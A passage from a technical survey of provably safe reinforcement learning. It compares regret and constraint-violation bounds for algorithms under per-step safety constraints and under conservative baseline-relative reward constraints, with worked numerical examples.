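*Provably Efficient RL for Linear MDPs under Instantaneous Safety Constraints* (Roknilamouki, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) found and repaired a mistake in Amani and colleagues' regret proof. The proof has to cover every estimate of future reward that the algorithm might produce, so it checks a finite collection of estimates that comes close to all the others. The mistake was in the size of this collection, which Amani and colleagues took from a problem without constraints, where a small change in the estimated value of each action changes the best value only slightly.

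When actions must pass a safety test, a small change in the estimated costs can also remove the best action from the certified set. Roknilamouki and colleagues show that star-convexity limits the resulting loss, because a slightly scaled-down version of the removed action still passes the test. The repair puts a factor of $1/d$ inside a logarithm that was already in the bound. With $d=5$ features, a million episodes, $\delta=0.05$ and a slack of 0.01, the affected term grows by only about 12%. The safety guarantee doesn't depend on the faulty step.

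They also add a separate bonus for uncertainty about cost, with a smaller multiplier. Their regret bound is of order $(1+1/d)H^2\sqrt{D^3K}$ up to logarithmic factors, with one fewer factor of $H$ in the term that depends on the slack.

Star-convexity often fails on real roads. A car at an intersection may be able to wait for traffic or accelerate and merge ahead of it, but any speed in between would cause a collision. For such cases, Roknilamouki and colleagues replace star-convexity with two local conditions. The agent must be able to make small changes to the safe action in every direction, and it must be able to scale back actions whose cost is close to the limit.

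The NCS-LSVI algorithm starts by making small random changes to the safe action. These are safe because cost is linear in the features, so a small enough change in features raises the cost by less than the slack. Linearity also lets the agent extrapolate from these changes to distant actions. But the agent learns little from each episode of small changes. If it may move only 0.01 in feature space, the theorem requires at least 2.8 million such episodes for 5 features and 10 steps.

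In a simulated merging task, the algorithm never broke its safety constraint, which was only to stay in the lane. Its regret was sublinear after the first 2,000 episodes. A separately trained module blocked actions that would cause a collision, so the experiment doesn't show that the agent can learn to avoid collisions.

### Planning around dead ends

LSVI-NEW, the algorithm of Shi and colleagues, uses a similar cost estimate but has to look further ahead. Working backwards from the last step, it certifies an action only if two conditions hold:

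- The pessimistic cost is within the limit for every possible next state.
- Every possible next state has a certified action of its own.

If every action in some state at step 4 can lead to disaster at step 5, the agent excludes that state, and then every action at step 3 that might lead to it.

The agent must therefore resolve uncertainty about later steps before it can use a good early action. Shi and colleagues add bonuses for uncertain transitions, uncertain parts of the future and uncertainty at the first step. They also assume that similar choices have similar rewards and lead to similar futures. Without this assumption, a safe action close to the best one might yield much less reward.

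Their regret bound is of order $H^3\sqrt{D^3K}/\Delta$. Here $\Delta$ is the slack of the most costly known transition, minus the amount that cost can vary between the possible next states of a single action. Unpredictable transitions therefore reduce $\Delta$. They also prove that every safe algorithm has regret of at least order $\max\{DH\sqrt K,\ H/\Delta^2\}$ on some problem.

### Learning without a known safe action

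Neither kind of prior knowledge is available in every application. Xiong, Du and Huang, in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, a paper from the 2023 NeurIPS conference, study tabular problems in which the agent knows only that some safe policy exists. At the start it knows nothing about the environment, so they conclude that zero violation is impossible. They instead bound the positive-part total, summed over every step of every episode:

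$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\big[c(s_h^k)-\tau\big]_+ .$$

SUCBVI assumes that cost depends only on the state. Unlike the pessimistic methods, it treats every state as safe until it has data to the contrary. It also assumes that an action leads only to the next states already observed. It then excludes dead ends with a backward pass like LSVI-NEW's, and the excluded region grows as the agent learns.

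The total violation is at most of order

$$\sqrt{SHK}+S^2AH^2 ,$$

up to logarithms. The first term comes from states whose cost the agent has underestimated. The second comes from surprises, since each of the $S^2AH$ possible transitions can surprise the agent once, and up to $H$ steps may then go wrong. With 10 states, 5 actions and 10 steps, the second term is 50,000 and remains the larger one until 25 million episodes. If every unsafe state exceeds the limit by at least a fixed amount, the total violation grows only logarithmically with $K$.

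Xiong and colleagues also prove that the growth rate is unavoidable. Any algorithm whose expected regret is at most $HK/24$ on every problem has a total violation of at least order $\sqrt{SHK}$ on some problem. The regret of SUCBVI is of order $H^2\sqrt{SAK}$. (One theorem in the paper gives a bound smaller by $\sqrt H$, but the abstract and the size of the algorithm's bonus support the larger figure.)

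In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Instantaneous Constraints* (2023), Wei, Liu and Ying obtain similar results with linear features. They assume that every state has a safe action, but the agent isn't told which one. It lowers each action's estimated value by a penalty proportional to the action's estimated excess cost. The penalty weight is at least $k$ after $k$ episodes, so the agent takes most of its risks early and becomes stricter. The table omits constants, logarithms and terms that don't grow with $K$.

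| Algorithm | What the agent knows at the start | Total violation | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLUCB-QVI, as revised in 2025 | a safe action in every state, with its cost | 0 | $(1+1/d)H^2\sqrt{D^3K}$ |
| LSVI-NEW | one safe route with its costs, and all possible next states | 0 | $H^3\sqrt{D^3K}/\Delta$ |
| LSVI-AE (Wei and colleagues) | that every state has a safe action | $H\sqrt{DK}$ | $H^2\sqrt{D^3K}$ |
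| SUCBVI | that a safe policy exists | $\sqrt{SHK}$ | $H^2\sqrt{SAK}$ |

### Bounds that depend on the problem

These bounds are for the hardest problem of a given size. In October 2026, Zuo, Stradi and colleagues proved in *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* that some problems are much easier, and identified what makes them easier. As with SUCBVI, their agent knows only that a safe policy exists, but cost may depend on the action as well as the state.

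They observe that a safety limit can make learning easier. If the limit rules out every action with an unpredictable outcome, the agent no longer has to learn what those actions earn on average. They measure this effect with $\mathrm{Var}^*$, the largest variance of total reward under any safe policy.

Finding out which actions are unsafe can still be hard, and a separate number $\mathcal C$ measures how hard. An action that exceeds the limit by 0.1 contributes $1/0.1^2=100$ to $\mathcal C$. The contribution grows as the excess shrinks, because smaller excesses take more data to detect. Suppose another action is within the limit but leads, with probability 0.01, to a state whose only action exceeds the limit by 0.1. It contributes $100/0.01=10{,}000$, because the agent rarely reaches that state. $\mathcal C$ is the sum of these contributions over all states that a safe policy can reach.

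Their algorithm, SVAE, is optimistic about safety, as SUCBVI is, and scales its reward bonuses to the variance it observes. Its regret is at most of order

$$\sqrt{SAHK\,\mathrm{Var}^*}+S\sqrt{AH^3\min\{K,\mathcal C\}}+S^2AH^2 .$$

If every safe policy earns a fixed total reward, the first term vanishes and the regret grows only logarithmically once $K$ exceeds $\mathcal C$. On the hardest problems $\mathcal C$ is larger than $K$, and the bound becomes $S\sqrt{AH^3K}$. This is worse than SUCBVI's bound when there are more states than steps, but SUCBVI covers only costs that depend on the state.

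The agent still breaks the limit while it learns, by a total of order $H\sqrt{SAK}+S^2AH^2$. Zuo and colleagues also prove a lower bound on regret that depends on both the variance and the difficulty of identifying unsafe actions, so low variance alone doesn't make a problem easy. Their upper bound exceeds the lower bound's identification term by a factor of $H\sqrt S$.

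## Keeping total reward above a fraction of the baseline's

Sometimes there is no separate cost to limit, and the concern is that a learning agent will do worse than the policy it replaces. The baseline is the policy already in use, and the limit applies to lost reward. For example, a shop that orders its stock by a sensible rule might try other rules, as long as doing so never leaves it much poorer than the old rule would have.

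Write $V_0=V_r^{\pi_0}$ for the baseline's expected reward per episode. The conservative constraint on total reward is

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}V_r^{\pi_j}\ \ge\ (1-\alpha)\,k\,V_0\qquad\text{for every }k=1,\dots,K,$$

and it must hold with probability at least $1-\delta$. The user picks $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. With $\alpha=0.1$, the agent may never be more than 10% behind the baseline, counting from the first episode. Good episodes can make up for bad ones, but only if they come first, because the inequality has to hold after every episode. Since there is no cost limit, regret compares the agent with the best policy of all, whose expected reward is $V^*$.

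### The conservative budget

The surplus over the constraint after $k$ episodes is the conservative budget:

$$Z_k=\sum_{j=1}^{k}\big(V_r^{\pi_j}-(1-\alpha)V_0\big).$$

The agent satisfies the constraint as long as the budget never becomes negative. Each baseline episode adds $\alpha V_0$ to the budget, and any policy that earns less than $(1-\alpha)V_0$ reduces it.

The idea comes from *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016), which studied bandit problems, where each episode is a single choice between a few actions. In its example, a manager wants to improve a company's website but can't afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any time. The obvious plan, BudgetFirst, is to keep the existing website until the budget, meaning the reward earned above the required minimum, covers everything a standard learning algorithm might lose in the rest of the run. The paper's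 own algorithm, Conservative UCB, instead alternates between building up the budget and spending it. In each round, it picks the action with the highest optimistic reward estimate and takes it only if the budget would stay at zero or above under pessimistic estimates. Otherwise, it uses the existing website.

Suppose there are $A = 10$ alternatives and $K = 10^6$ rounds, the website earns $V_0 = 0.6$ per round, and $\alpha = 0.1$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the regret bound is about 53,000 for BudgetFirst and 3,300 for Conservative UCB. The BudgetFirst bound multiplies the usual regret of order $\sqrt{AK}$ by $1/(\alpha V_0)$, while the Conservative UCB bound only adds $A/(\alpha V_0)$ to it.

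### Nine baseline episodes for one trial

With the same figures, the constraint requires an average of 0.54 per episode, and each baseline episode earns 0.06 more than that. If the agent knows nothing about a new policy, it can be sure only that the policy will earn at least 0. A trial could therefore fall 0.54 short, so the agent has to run the baseline nine times first. After the tenth episode it has earned at least 5.4, which is exactly what the constraint requires.

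Each trial uses less of the budget as data come in. Once the agent can certify that the new policy earns at least 0.3, a trial uses 0.24, the amount that four baseline episodes add. When the certified value reaches 0.54, a trial uses none of the budget, and above 0.54 a trial adds to it. If the new policy really earns 0.8, the agent will eventually certify more than 0.54 and will no longer need the baseline.

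Better estimates can also restore budget that the agent has spent. Conservative UCB recalculates the lower bounds for all its past trials in every round. If it counted 20 trials of an action as earning nothing and can now certify a mean reward of at least 0.3 for that action, it gains 6 units of budget, as much as 100 baseline episodes would add.

The calculation uses the baseline's expected reward, $V_0$, which Wu and colleagues at first assume the agent knows because the baseline has been in use for a long time. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) makes the same assumption for problems in which the available actions change from round to round. An agent that doesn't know $V_0$ can estimate it along the way, and Wu and colleagues prove a regret bound of the same order for that case.

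### One episode of the conservative algorithm

*Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) extended the method to problems with several states and steps. Its algorithm for fixed-length episodes builds on UCB-VI, a standard optimistic algorithm for unconstrained tabular problems. Episode $k$ goes as follows.

1. Compute an optimistic policy $\pi_k$ from the data so far, as UCB-VI would.
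2. Compute a lower bound $\underline v_k$ on the expected reward of $\pi_k$.
3. Let $E$ be the set of earlier episodes in which the agent ran an optimistic policy, and $n$ the number in which it ran the baseline. Check whether
$$\sum_{l\in E}\underline v_l+\underline v_k+nV_0\ \ge\ (1-\alpha)\,k\,V_0 .$$
4. If so, run $\pi_k$ and record the data. If not, run the baseline.

The left side of the test is the least total reward the agent can have earned by the end of the episode if it runs $\pi_k$. Running the baseline instead is always allowed, because it raises the left side by $V_0$ and the right side by only $(1-\alpha)V_0$.

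For step 2 the agent works backwards from the last step of the episode:

$$\underline v_{k,h}(s)=\sum_a\pi_h(a\mid s)\Big[\hat r(s,a)-b(s,a)+\sum_{s'}\hat P(s'\mid s,a)\,\underline v_{k,h+1}(s')\Big].$$

The amount $b$ allows for error, like the one in DOPE and OptPess-LP, but the agent subtracts it from reward instead of adding it to cost. On the good event, every $\underline v_l$ is at or below the true value, so the constraint holds in every episode.

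The agent never has to certify each policy in isolation before running it. If the budget is large enough, it may run a policy whose reward has a lower bound of zero, whereas OptPess-LP and DOPE would not run a policy that failed the cost test.

### When the agent never starts afresh

The test is simple because every episode starts from the same conditions. Garcelon and colleagues mostly study the harder case, in which the agent acts without interruption and continues from whatever state it has reached. For example, a shop's stock at the end of one month is its opening stock for the next.

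Suppose the baseline earns 0.6 per step and $\alpha$ is 0.1. A trial lasts one step, earns nothing, and leaves the agent in a state from which even the baseline earns nothing for the next ten steps. The trial then reduces the budget by 5.94, instead of the 0.54 it would use if the baseline earned its normal reward right away, and it takes 99 normal baseline steps to make up the loss. The budget keeps falling during those ten steps even though the agent is running the baseline, so switching back to the baseline no longer guarantees that the constraint holds.

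It also becomes harder to say which rewards the constraint should compare. Garcelon and colleagues consider four possibilities:

- **Long-run averages.** Each policy has a gain, its average reward per step if it runs forever. Comparing gains ignores what the agent earns on the way to that average, which may be much less.
- **Rewards received.** No agent can guarantee that these stay close to the baseline's, since even the best policy can have a run of bad luck. Allowing for luck would require a margin that grows as the square root of the number of steps.
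- **Expected reward of the learning algorithm.** This averages over everything that might have happened during learning, including policies the agent never ran. The agent sees only one run, so it can't estimate this average well.
- **Expected reward of the policies that the agent ran.** The sequence of policies is treated as fixed, and the expectation covers only the environment's randomness and the policies' own.

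They adopt the last one, which reduces to the constraint above when the agent works in episodes.

*A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) applies the constraint to rewards received, with health care and investment in mind. It studies one-step problems in which the baseline gives a known, constant reward, so the baseline's reward doesn't vary by chance. If no reward can be negative, the agent can count each trial's reward as zero until it sees the result.

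### Conservative UCRL2

The algorithm for uninterrupted learning, conservative UCRL2, works in phases and may change its policy only between them. Its lower bound for a phase of $T$ steps is

$$T\,g^- - w^- ,$$

where $g^-$ is the lowest gain the policy could have in any environment consistent with the data. The allowance $w^-$ covers a bad starting state. The agent adds up these bounds for all phases so far, using known values for phases in which it ran the baseline, and compares the total with an upper bound on what the baseline would have earned.

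The agent must decide whether to use a new policy before a phase starts, without knowing how long the phase will last. UCRL2 ends a phase when it has doubled the data on some state-action pair. The conservative version also ends a phase once it is one step longer than the previous one. If the new policy's certified gain is below $(1-\alpha)$ times the baseline's, the agent subtracts the shortfall over a phase of that maximum length from its budget.

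Every change of policy uses up some budget. In an inventory problem that Garcelon and colleagues simulated, the baseline's gain is 0.565 and its starting-state allowance is 0.651. At $\alpha=0.1$, playing the baseline adds 0.0565 to the budget per step, so it takes about 12 steps to build up one allowance.

The regret of conservative UCRL2 grows as the square root of the number of steps, like that of UCRL2. The bound on the time spent on the baseline grows at the same rate, whereas for learning in episodes it grows only logarithmically. The bound for uninterrupted learning also contains the longest average time that any policy takes to get from one state to another, while UCRL2's bound depends only on how long the fastest policy takes.

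The two times can differ greatly. Suppose a corridor has six rooms, and each attempt to move left or right succeeds 90% of the time and otherwise moves the agent the opposite way. A policy that always tries to go right gets from the left end to the right end in about 6 steps on average, while one that always tries to go left takes about 83,000. The agent has to use the longer time because it must bound the reward of whatever policy it has run, including bad ones. Garcelon and colleagues leave open whether conservative exploration has to depend on the longer time.

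### Experiments

In the inventory problem, a shop can hold up to 6 items and faces random monthly demand. The baseline is an ordering rule that earns 0.565 per step, and the best policy earns 0.603. Over 70,000 steps and 100 runs, conservative UCRL2 met the constraint for every $\alpha$ tested. Its regret at first grew as fast as the baseline's, and it took longer to catch up with UCRL2 when $\alpha$ was small. The agent re-evaluated its past policies in each phase, which improves the budget estimate, but the regret proof doesn't cover this re-evaluation.

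A maintenance problem with 121 states had a stricter limit, $\alpha=0.001$, and a baseline that earned 0.82 against a best possible 0.89. UCRL2 violated the constraint in 53% of the first 140,000 steps and caused several complete system failures. The conservative version never violated it. In a small grid world with 10-step episodes and $\alpha=0.05$, UCB-VI violated the constraint in 83% of the first 300 episodes.

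UCB-VI therefore needs a safeguard, but the theory greatly overstates how long the safeguard takes. The bound on baseline episodes is of order

$$\frac{H^5S^2A}{\alpha V_0\,(\alpha V_0+\Delta_0)},\qquad \Delta_0=V^*-V_0 .$$

The full formula gives about 1.7 billion baseline episodes for a problem with 10 states, 5 actions, 10 steps and $\alpha=0.1$, even with the logarithms set to 1. In this example, the baseline earns 6 per episode and the best policy earns 8.

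### Turning an unconstrained algorithm into a conservative one

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *A Reduction-Based Framework for Conservative Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, found a much smaller bound by asking how much budget an ordinary learning algorithm needs. Suppose the algorithm's regret after $t$ episodes is at most $C\sqrt t$. The constraint lies $\alpha V_0+\Delta_0$ below the best policy's reward in each episode, so after $t$ exploring episodes the algorithm is behind the constraint by at most

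$$C\sqrt t-(\alpha V_0+\Delta_0)\,t .$$

This deficit rises at first, because the algorithm makes its worst mistakes early, and then falls. It peaks at $C^2/\big(4(\alpha V_0+\Delta_0)\big)$, so the agent needs to save only that much reward, however long it learns. Each baseline episode saves $\alpha V_0$.

With $V_0=0.6$, $V^*=0.8$, $\alpha=0.1$ and $C=10$, the deficit peaks at about 96 after 370 exploring episodes and disappears after about 1,480. To cover the peak, the agent has to run the baseline for about 1,600 episodes. Each one earns 0.2 less than the optimal policy would, which adds about 320 to the regret. The ordinary regret bound for a million episodes is 10,000.

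The table repeats the calculation for other values, keeping $V^*=0.8$ and $C=10$.

| $\alpha$ | Baseline's reward $V_0$ | Baseline episodes needed | Reward lost in them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 1,600 | 320 |
| 0.01 | 0.6 | 20,200 | 4,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 3,500 | 2,500 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 1,600 | 790 |
| 0.1 | 0.79 | 3,600 | 36 |

Making $\alpha$ ten times smaller makes the regret added by the constraint more than ten times larger. A poor baseline has to be run for many episodes because each one builds up little slack in the constraint, and each adds a lot of regret. An almost optimal baseline also needs many episodes, because the learning algorithm has little chance to build up slack by outperforming it, but these episodes add almost no regret. Wu and colleagues' bound of $A/(\alpha V_0)$ doesn't account for how little regret an almost optimal baseline adds.

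Yang and colleagues give two ways to use the result. The first, for an agent that knows $\Delta_0$, is to run the baseline for the required number of episodes and then run the ordinary algorithm without further checks. This is BudgetFirst with a much smaller budget, and its regret is optimal up to logarithmic factors when the ordinary algorithm's is.

Without $\Delta_0$, the agent uses essentially the test of Garcelon and colleagues. It can wrap any algorithm that supplies a lower bound on each policy's reward along with the policy, as long as the gaps between the bounds and the true rewards add up to at most order $C\sqrt K$. While the agent runs the baseline, the wrapped algorithm waits, so its original regret analysis still applies. In both cases the regret is at most of order

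$$C\sqrt K+\frac{C^2\Delta_0}{\alpha V_0\,(\alpha V_0+\Delta_0)} .$$

They also prove a lower bound of the same form, with $C$ replaced by the constant in the lower bound for the unconstrained problem. An agent that often runs the baseline loses $\Delta_0$ each time, and one that runs it less often has too little reward saved when the deficit peaks. The next table gives $C^2$ in each bound, without constants and logarithms.

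| Problem | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| One step, $A$ actions | $A$ | $A$ |
| One step, reward linear in $D$ features | $D^2$ | $D^2$ |
| Tabular, $H$ steps | $H^3SA$ | $H^3SA$ |
| Linear in $D$ features, $H$ steps | $D^2H^3$ | $D^3H^4$ |

For tabular problems, the second term is smaller than Garcelon and colleagues' by a factor of $H^2S$, which is 1,000 when there are 10 states and 10 steps.

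The extra regret from being conservative doesn't grow with $K$, whereas under a cost limit the factor $1/\rho$ multiplies $\sqrt K$. This is because the best policy under a cost limit usually lies exactly at the limit, while the best policy under the baseline constraint earns more than the constraint requires. Once the agent is close to that policy, the constraint no longer restricts its choices.

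### Comparisons instead of rewards, and a smaller allowance

Two papers from October 2026 change what the agent observes or how much it may lose. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2026) studies an agent that shows a user two items and learns only which one the user prefers. The budget test above needs a lower bound on reward, but comparisons give information only about differences in reward. Deb and colleagues show that an established test for numerical rewards can lead to linear regret in this setting, even if the agent knows how good the baseline is.

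Each item's score is its probability of beating the best available item, so the best item scores 0.5. The score of the better item in each pair shown, summed over rounds, must stay above $1-\alpha$ times the baseline's total. If both items are within $c$ of the best in utility, the pair scores at least $0.5-c/4$. With a baseline score of 0.4 and $\alpha=0.05$, the constraint requires 0.38 per round, but a pair with $c=1$ is guaranteed only 0.25, which is 0.13 short. Each round of the baseline scores 0.02 more than required, so covering the shortfall takes the surplus from six and a half baseline rounds.

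The fallback also has to change, because the agent learns nothing from comparing the baseline with itself. Instead, the agent shows the baseline next to the promising item it would learn most from. This satisfies the constraint because only the better of the two items counts, though the user may still see one poor option.

In simulations with 50 items and $\alpha=0.05$, the ordinary algorithm's average total fell to 84% of the baseline's and stayed below the required 95% for about 100 rounds. The conservative version never fell below 99%, but had 1.39 times the ordinary algorithm's regret. Both used much narrower confidence widths than the theorem requires, so its guarantee doesn't cover these runs and the evidence of safety is only experimental. Deb and colleagues leave open how to extend the method to policies that run for several steps.

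With $V_0=0.6$ and $\alpha=0.1$, the fractional constraint lets an agent finish a million episodes with 60,000 less total reward than the baseline. *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) replaces the fraction with a limit on total loss that grows only logarithmically. Its agent chooses combinations, such as the roads that make up a route, and mixes a learning algorithm with the baseline, starting at equal weights. It doubles the learner's weight when the data show a large enough advantage over the baseline. If the learner's estimated regret exceeds its budget, the agent doubles that budget and starts again with a smaller weight.

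The protection holds only on average over the agent's possible runs, and it requires the baseline to use each component at least some of the time. In route planning, for example, every road must lie on some route that the baseline takes. Hu and colleagues show that without this condition, keeping the loss to the baseline this small can force almost linear regret against the best action.

### What a saved budget allows

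Total reward can stay close to the baseline's despite a long run of very bad episodes. In the example with $V_0=0.6$ and $\alpha=0.1$, 900 baseline episodes earn 54 more than the constraint requires, which is enough for 100 episodes in a row that earn nothing. If a reward of 1 stands for a patient who recovers, the constraint allows 100 consecutive patients to receive a treatment that helps none of them, after 900 patients have received the standard one.

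The more reward the agent has earned above the required level, the larger its budget. An agent that has earned 0.8 per episode for 10,000 episodes has a budget of 2,600, so it could go about 4,800 episodes with no reward and still satisfy the constraint. A low-regret algorithm is unlikely to do this, but the constraint allows it. Good episodes cancel bad ones, as in the signed total of cost violations, except that here the good episodes have to come first.

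For the company in Wu and colleagues' example this is acceptable, because it needs cash overall and one bad day after many good ones does no lasting harm. *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020) relaxes the constraint further, applying it only at set checkpoints. Where each episode affects a different person, the constraint has to apply to every episode separately. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) does this for one-step problems by requiring every action to earn at least $1-\alpha$ times the baseline's reward. Under that rule, the agent in the example could never take an action certified to earn only 0, however long it had run the baseline.

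## Keeping every episode close to the baseline's reward

A stricter rule limits the loss in each episode separately. It sets a floor $F$ for expected reward and requires

$$\mathbb{P}\big(V_r^{\pi_k}\ge F\ \text{ for all } k=1,\dots,K\big)\ \ge\ 1-\delta .$$

The tolerated loss is $\kappa=V_0-F$, the gap between the baseline's expected reward and the floor. In the example with $V_0=0.6$ and $\alpha=0.1$, the floor is 0.54 and $\kappa$ is 0.06. An agent that stays above the floor in every episode also satisfies the constraint on total reward. The reverse is not true, because an agent with a large enough conservative budget may run a policy that earns nothing for an episode.

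### Lost reward as a cost

*Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2023) treats this problem as a special case of a CMDP. If the cost of each step is the reward it fails to earn, $c_h=1-r_h$, then a policy's expected cost is $H-V_r^{\pi}$. The policy meets the floor exactly when this cost is at most $\tau=H-F$. The baseline's expected cost is $H-V_0$, so its slack is $\kappa$.

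In the one-step example, the baseline has cost 0.4, the limit is 0.46, and the best policy has reward 0.8 and cost 0.2. The policy with the highest reward always has the lowest cost, so the Slater margin is $\kappa+\Delta_0$, where $\Delta_0=V^*-V_0$ is the baseline's gap to the best policy. In this example the margin is 0.26.

OptPess-LP and DOPE can enforce such a floor, but their bonuses and regret bounds account for a possible conflict between reward and safety. When the constraint is a floor on reward, there is no such conflict once the agent has learned enough. Li and colleagues use this fact in two algorithms, EpsMix and StepMix, which assume that the agent knows the rewards, the baseline policy and the floor, but not the transition probabilities or $V_0$.

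### EpsMix draws one policy per episode

Each episode of EpsMix goes as follows.

1. Compute an optimistic policy, a lower bound $\underline v$ on its expected reward, and a lower bound $\underline v_0$ on the baseline's.
2. If $\underline v\ge F$, run the optimistic policy.
3. If both bounds are below $F$, run the baseline.
4. Otherwise, run the optimistic policy with probability
$$p=\frac{\underline v_0-F}{\underline v_0-\underline v}$$
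and the baseline with probability $1-p$, for the whole episode.

Step 4 is the mixing rule of S-OPS with lost reward as the cost, except that EpsMix estimates the baseline's value. If the agent has run the baseline often enough to certify nearly all of its value of 0.6, it may run an optimistic policy it knows nothing about ($\underline v = 0$) in one episode out of ten. If it can certify a value of 0.3 for the optimistic policy, it may run that policy in one episode out of five. The conservative budget allows trials at the same rates. If the agent can certify only 0.57 for the baseline, it may run an untested policy in only one episode out of 19.

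The floor therefore doesn't reduce the average number of trials, but it prevents the agent from saving them up. After 900 baseline episodes, the constraint on total reward allows 100 trials in a row that earn nothing. With EpsMix, each episode has at most a one-in-ten chance of such a trial, and five in a row would occur in about 1% of runs of 1,000 episodes. If each episode treats one patient, every patient has an expected reward of at least 0.54 before the draw, whatever happened to earlier patients.

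Li and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee, like that of S-OPS, doesn't hold after the draw. A patient who draws an untested treatment is no better protected than one who receives it under the other rule.

### StepMix changes one step at a time

StepMix also combines the two policies, but by step within the episode. For each $h_0$ from 0 to $H$, it considers a candidate that follows the baseline for the first $h_0$ steps and the optimistic policy afterwards. The candidate with $h_0=H$ is the baseline and the one with $h_0=0$ is the optimistic policy. The agent computes a lower bound $\underline v_{h_0}$ for each candidate and finds the smallest $h_0$ whose bound is at or above the floor. If that is 0, it runs the optimistic policy, and if no candidate passes, it runs the baseline. Otherwise it mixes the passing candidate with its neighbour $h_0-1$, giving the neighbour the weight

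$$p=\frac{\underline v_{h_0}-F}{\underline v_{h_0}-\underline v_{h_0-1}} .$$

Suppose an episode has three steps and the floor is 0.54.

| Baseline steps before the switch | Lower bound on expected reward |
|---|---|
| 3 (baseline only) | 0.59 |
| 2 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 (optimistic policy only) | 0 |

The smallest $h_0$ that passes is 2, so the agent mixes it with $h_0=1$, using $p=0.03/0.07\approx0.43$. It takes the baseline's action at the first step, the optimistic policy's action with probability 0.43 at the second, and always the optimistic policy's action at the third. With the same estimates, EpsMix would run the optimistic policy for a whole episode about one time in 12.

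StepMix merges two candidate policies into a single policy that looks only at the current state and step. Merging policies this way is usually unsafe when the agent doesn't know how often each one reaches each state. StepMix's candidates differ at only one step, so they reach each state at that step equally often. Li and colleagues prove that the merged policy's expected reward is exactly the weighted average of the candidates' rewards, whatever the transition probabilities are. So if the reward floor is checked after the agent has fixed its policy, StepMix's policy would pass, but the policy that EpsMix draws might fail.

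The switch point moves towards the start of the episode as the agent learns. Until the switch point reaches the first step, the agent learns little about states it can reach only through the optimistic policy's early actions. In a one-step problem, StepMix and EpsMix are the same algorithm.

### A lower bound that uses the variance

Both algorithms compute their lower bounds backwards from the last step of the episode:

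$$\underline Q_h=\max\Big\{0,\ r_h+\hat P_h\underline V_{h+1}-3\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}_h\,L_1}{N}}-\frac{22H^2L_S}{N}-\frac2H\hat P_h\big(\bar V_{h+1}-\underline V_{h+1}\big)\Big\}.$$

$\bar V$ and $\underline V$ are the upper and lower estimates of future reward, $\hat P_h$ averages over next states, and $L_1$ and $L_S$ are logarithmic factors, with $L_S$ also growing with $S$. $\mathrm{Var}_h$ is the variance of $\bar V$ over the possible next states, so the agent subtracts less when it expects about the same future reward whichever state comes next. As in DOPE+, using the variance improves the dependence on $H$.

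The underlying inequality holds only for a value function fixed in advance, but the agent's policies depend on the data. Li and colleagues therefore compare each candidate with a fixed partner policy that follows the baseline for the same $h_0$ steps and the optimal policy afterwards. The agent doesn't need to know these partners, which appear only in the proof. The last two terms of the formula cover the remaining error, which is the difference between the candidate and its partner.

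Bounds of this kind are not linear in the occupancy measure, so a linear program can't find the best policy that passes the test. StepMix avoids this search and needs only $H+1$ policy evaluations.

The allowances are large. With 10 states, 5 actions, 10 steps, 10 million episodes and $\delta=0.05$, the term with $L_S$ alone exceeds 10, the maximum reward per episode, until a choice has about 45,000 visits.

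### The price in regret

The regret bound depends on how many episodes the agent spends on anything other than the optimistic policy. In each of these episodes, the lower bound for what it runs is at most $F$, which is at least $\kappa$ below the baseline's true value. The fixed partners earn at least $V_0$, so the agent's estimates must be off by at least $\kappa$. After $n$ such episodes, the errors add up to at least $n\kappa$, but new data keep their sum to order $\sqrt{H^3SAn}+H^3S^2A$. Therefore

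$$n\ \lesssim\ H^3SA\Big(\frac1{\kappa^2}+\frac S\kappa\Big).$$

Relative to the best policy, the baseline loses $\Delta_0$ in each of them. The total regret of either algorithm is of order

$$\sqrt{H^3SAK}+H^3S^2A+H^3SA\,\Delta_0\Big(\frac1{\kappa^2}+\frac S\kappa\Big).$$

The first term is the unavoidable regret of the unconstrained problem. The tolerated loss affects only the last term, which doesn't grow with $K$ except through logarithmic factors. If the floor is 0, every policy meets it and the last term disappears.

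The next table compares the bounds for 10 states, 5 actions, 10 steps and 10 million episodes, with constants and logarithms set to 1. The baseline earns 6, the best policy earns 8 and the tolerated loss is 0.6.

| Algorithm | Constraint on reward | Growth of the regret bound | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| OptPess-LP | each episode | $H^3S^{1.5}\sqrt{AK}/\kappa$ | 370 million |
| DOPE | each episode | $H^3S\sqrt{AK}/\kappa$ | 120 million |
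| StepMix and EpsMix | each episode | as above | 3.2 million |
| Yang and colleagues | total so far | $\sqrt{H^3SAK}+\dfrac{H^3SA\,\Delta_0}{\kappa(\kappa+\Delta_0)}$ | 0.8 million |

No agent can lose more than 80 million here, so the bounds for OptPess-LP and DOPE are uninformative. Always running the baseline loses 20 million. The table also leaves out constants that matter a great deal. Li and colleagues' proof lets errors grow by a factor of up to $1+13/H$ per step, which compounds to at most $e^{13}$, or about 440,000. Their bound on $n$ includes the square of this number and exceeds $10^{20}$ episodes in the example.

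Li and colleagues say their last term matches the lower bound of Yang and colleagues up to a constant, but its $1/\kappa^2$ part alone is larger by a factor of $1+\Delta_0/\kappa$. This factor is 4.3 when the baseline earns 0.6, the best policy earns 0.8 and the floor is 0.54, and it rises to 34 if the tolerated loss $\kappa$ shrinks to 0.006. The lower bound is for the weaker constraint on total reward, so it doesn't show whether a floor on every episode must lead to more regret.

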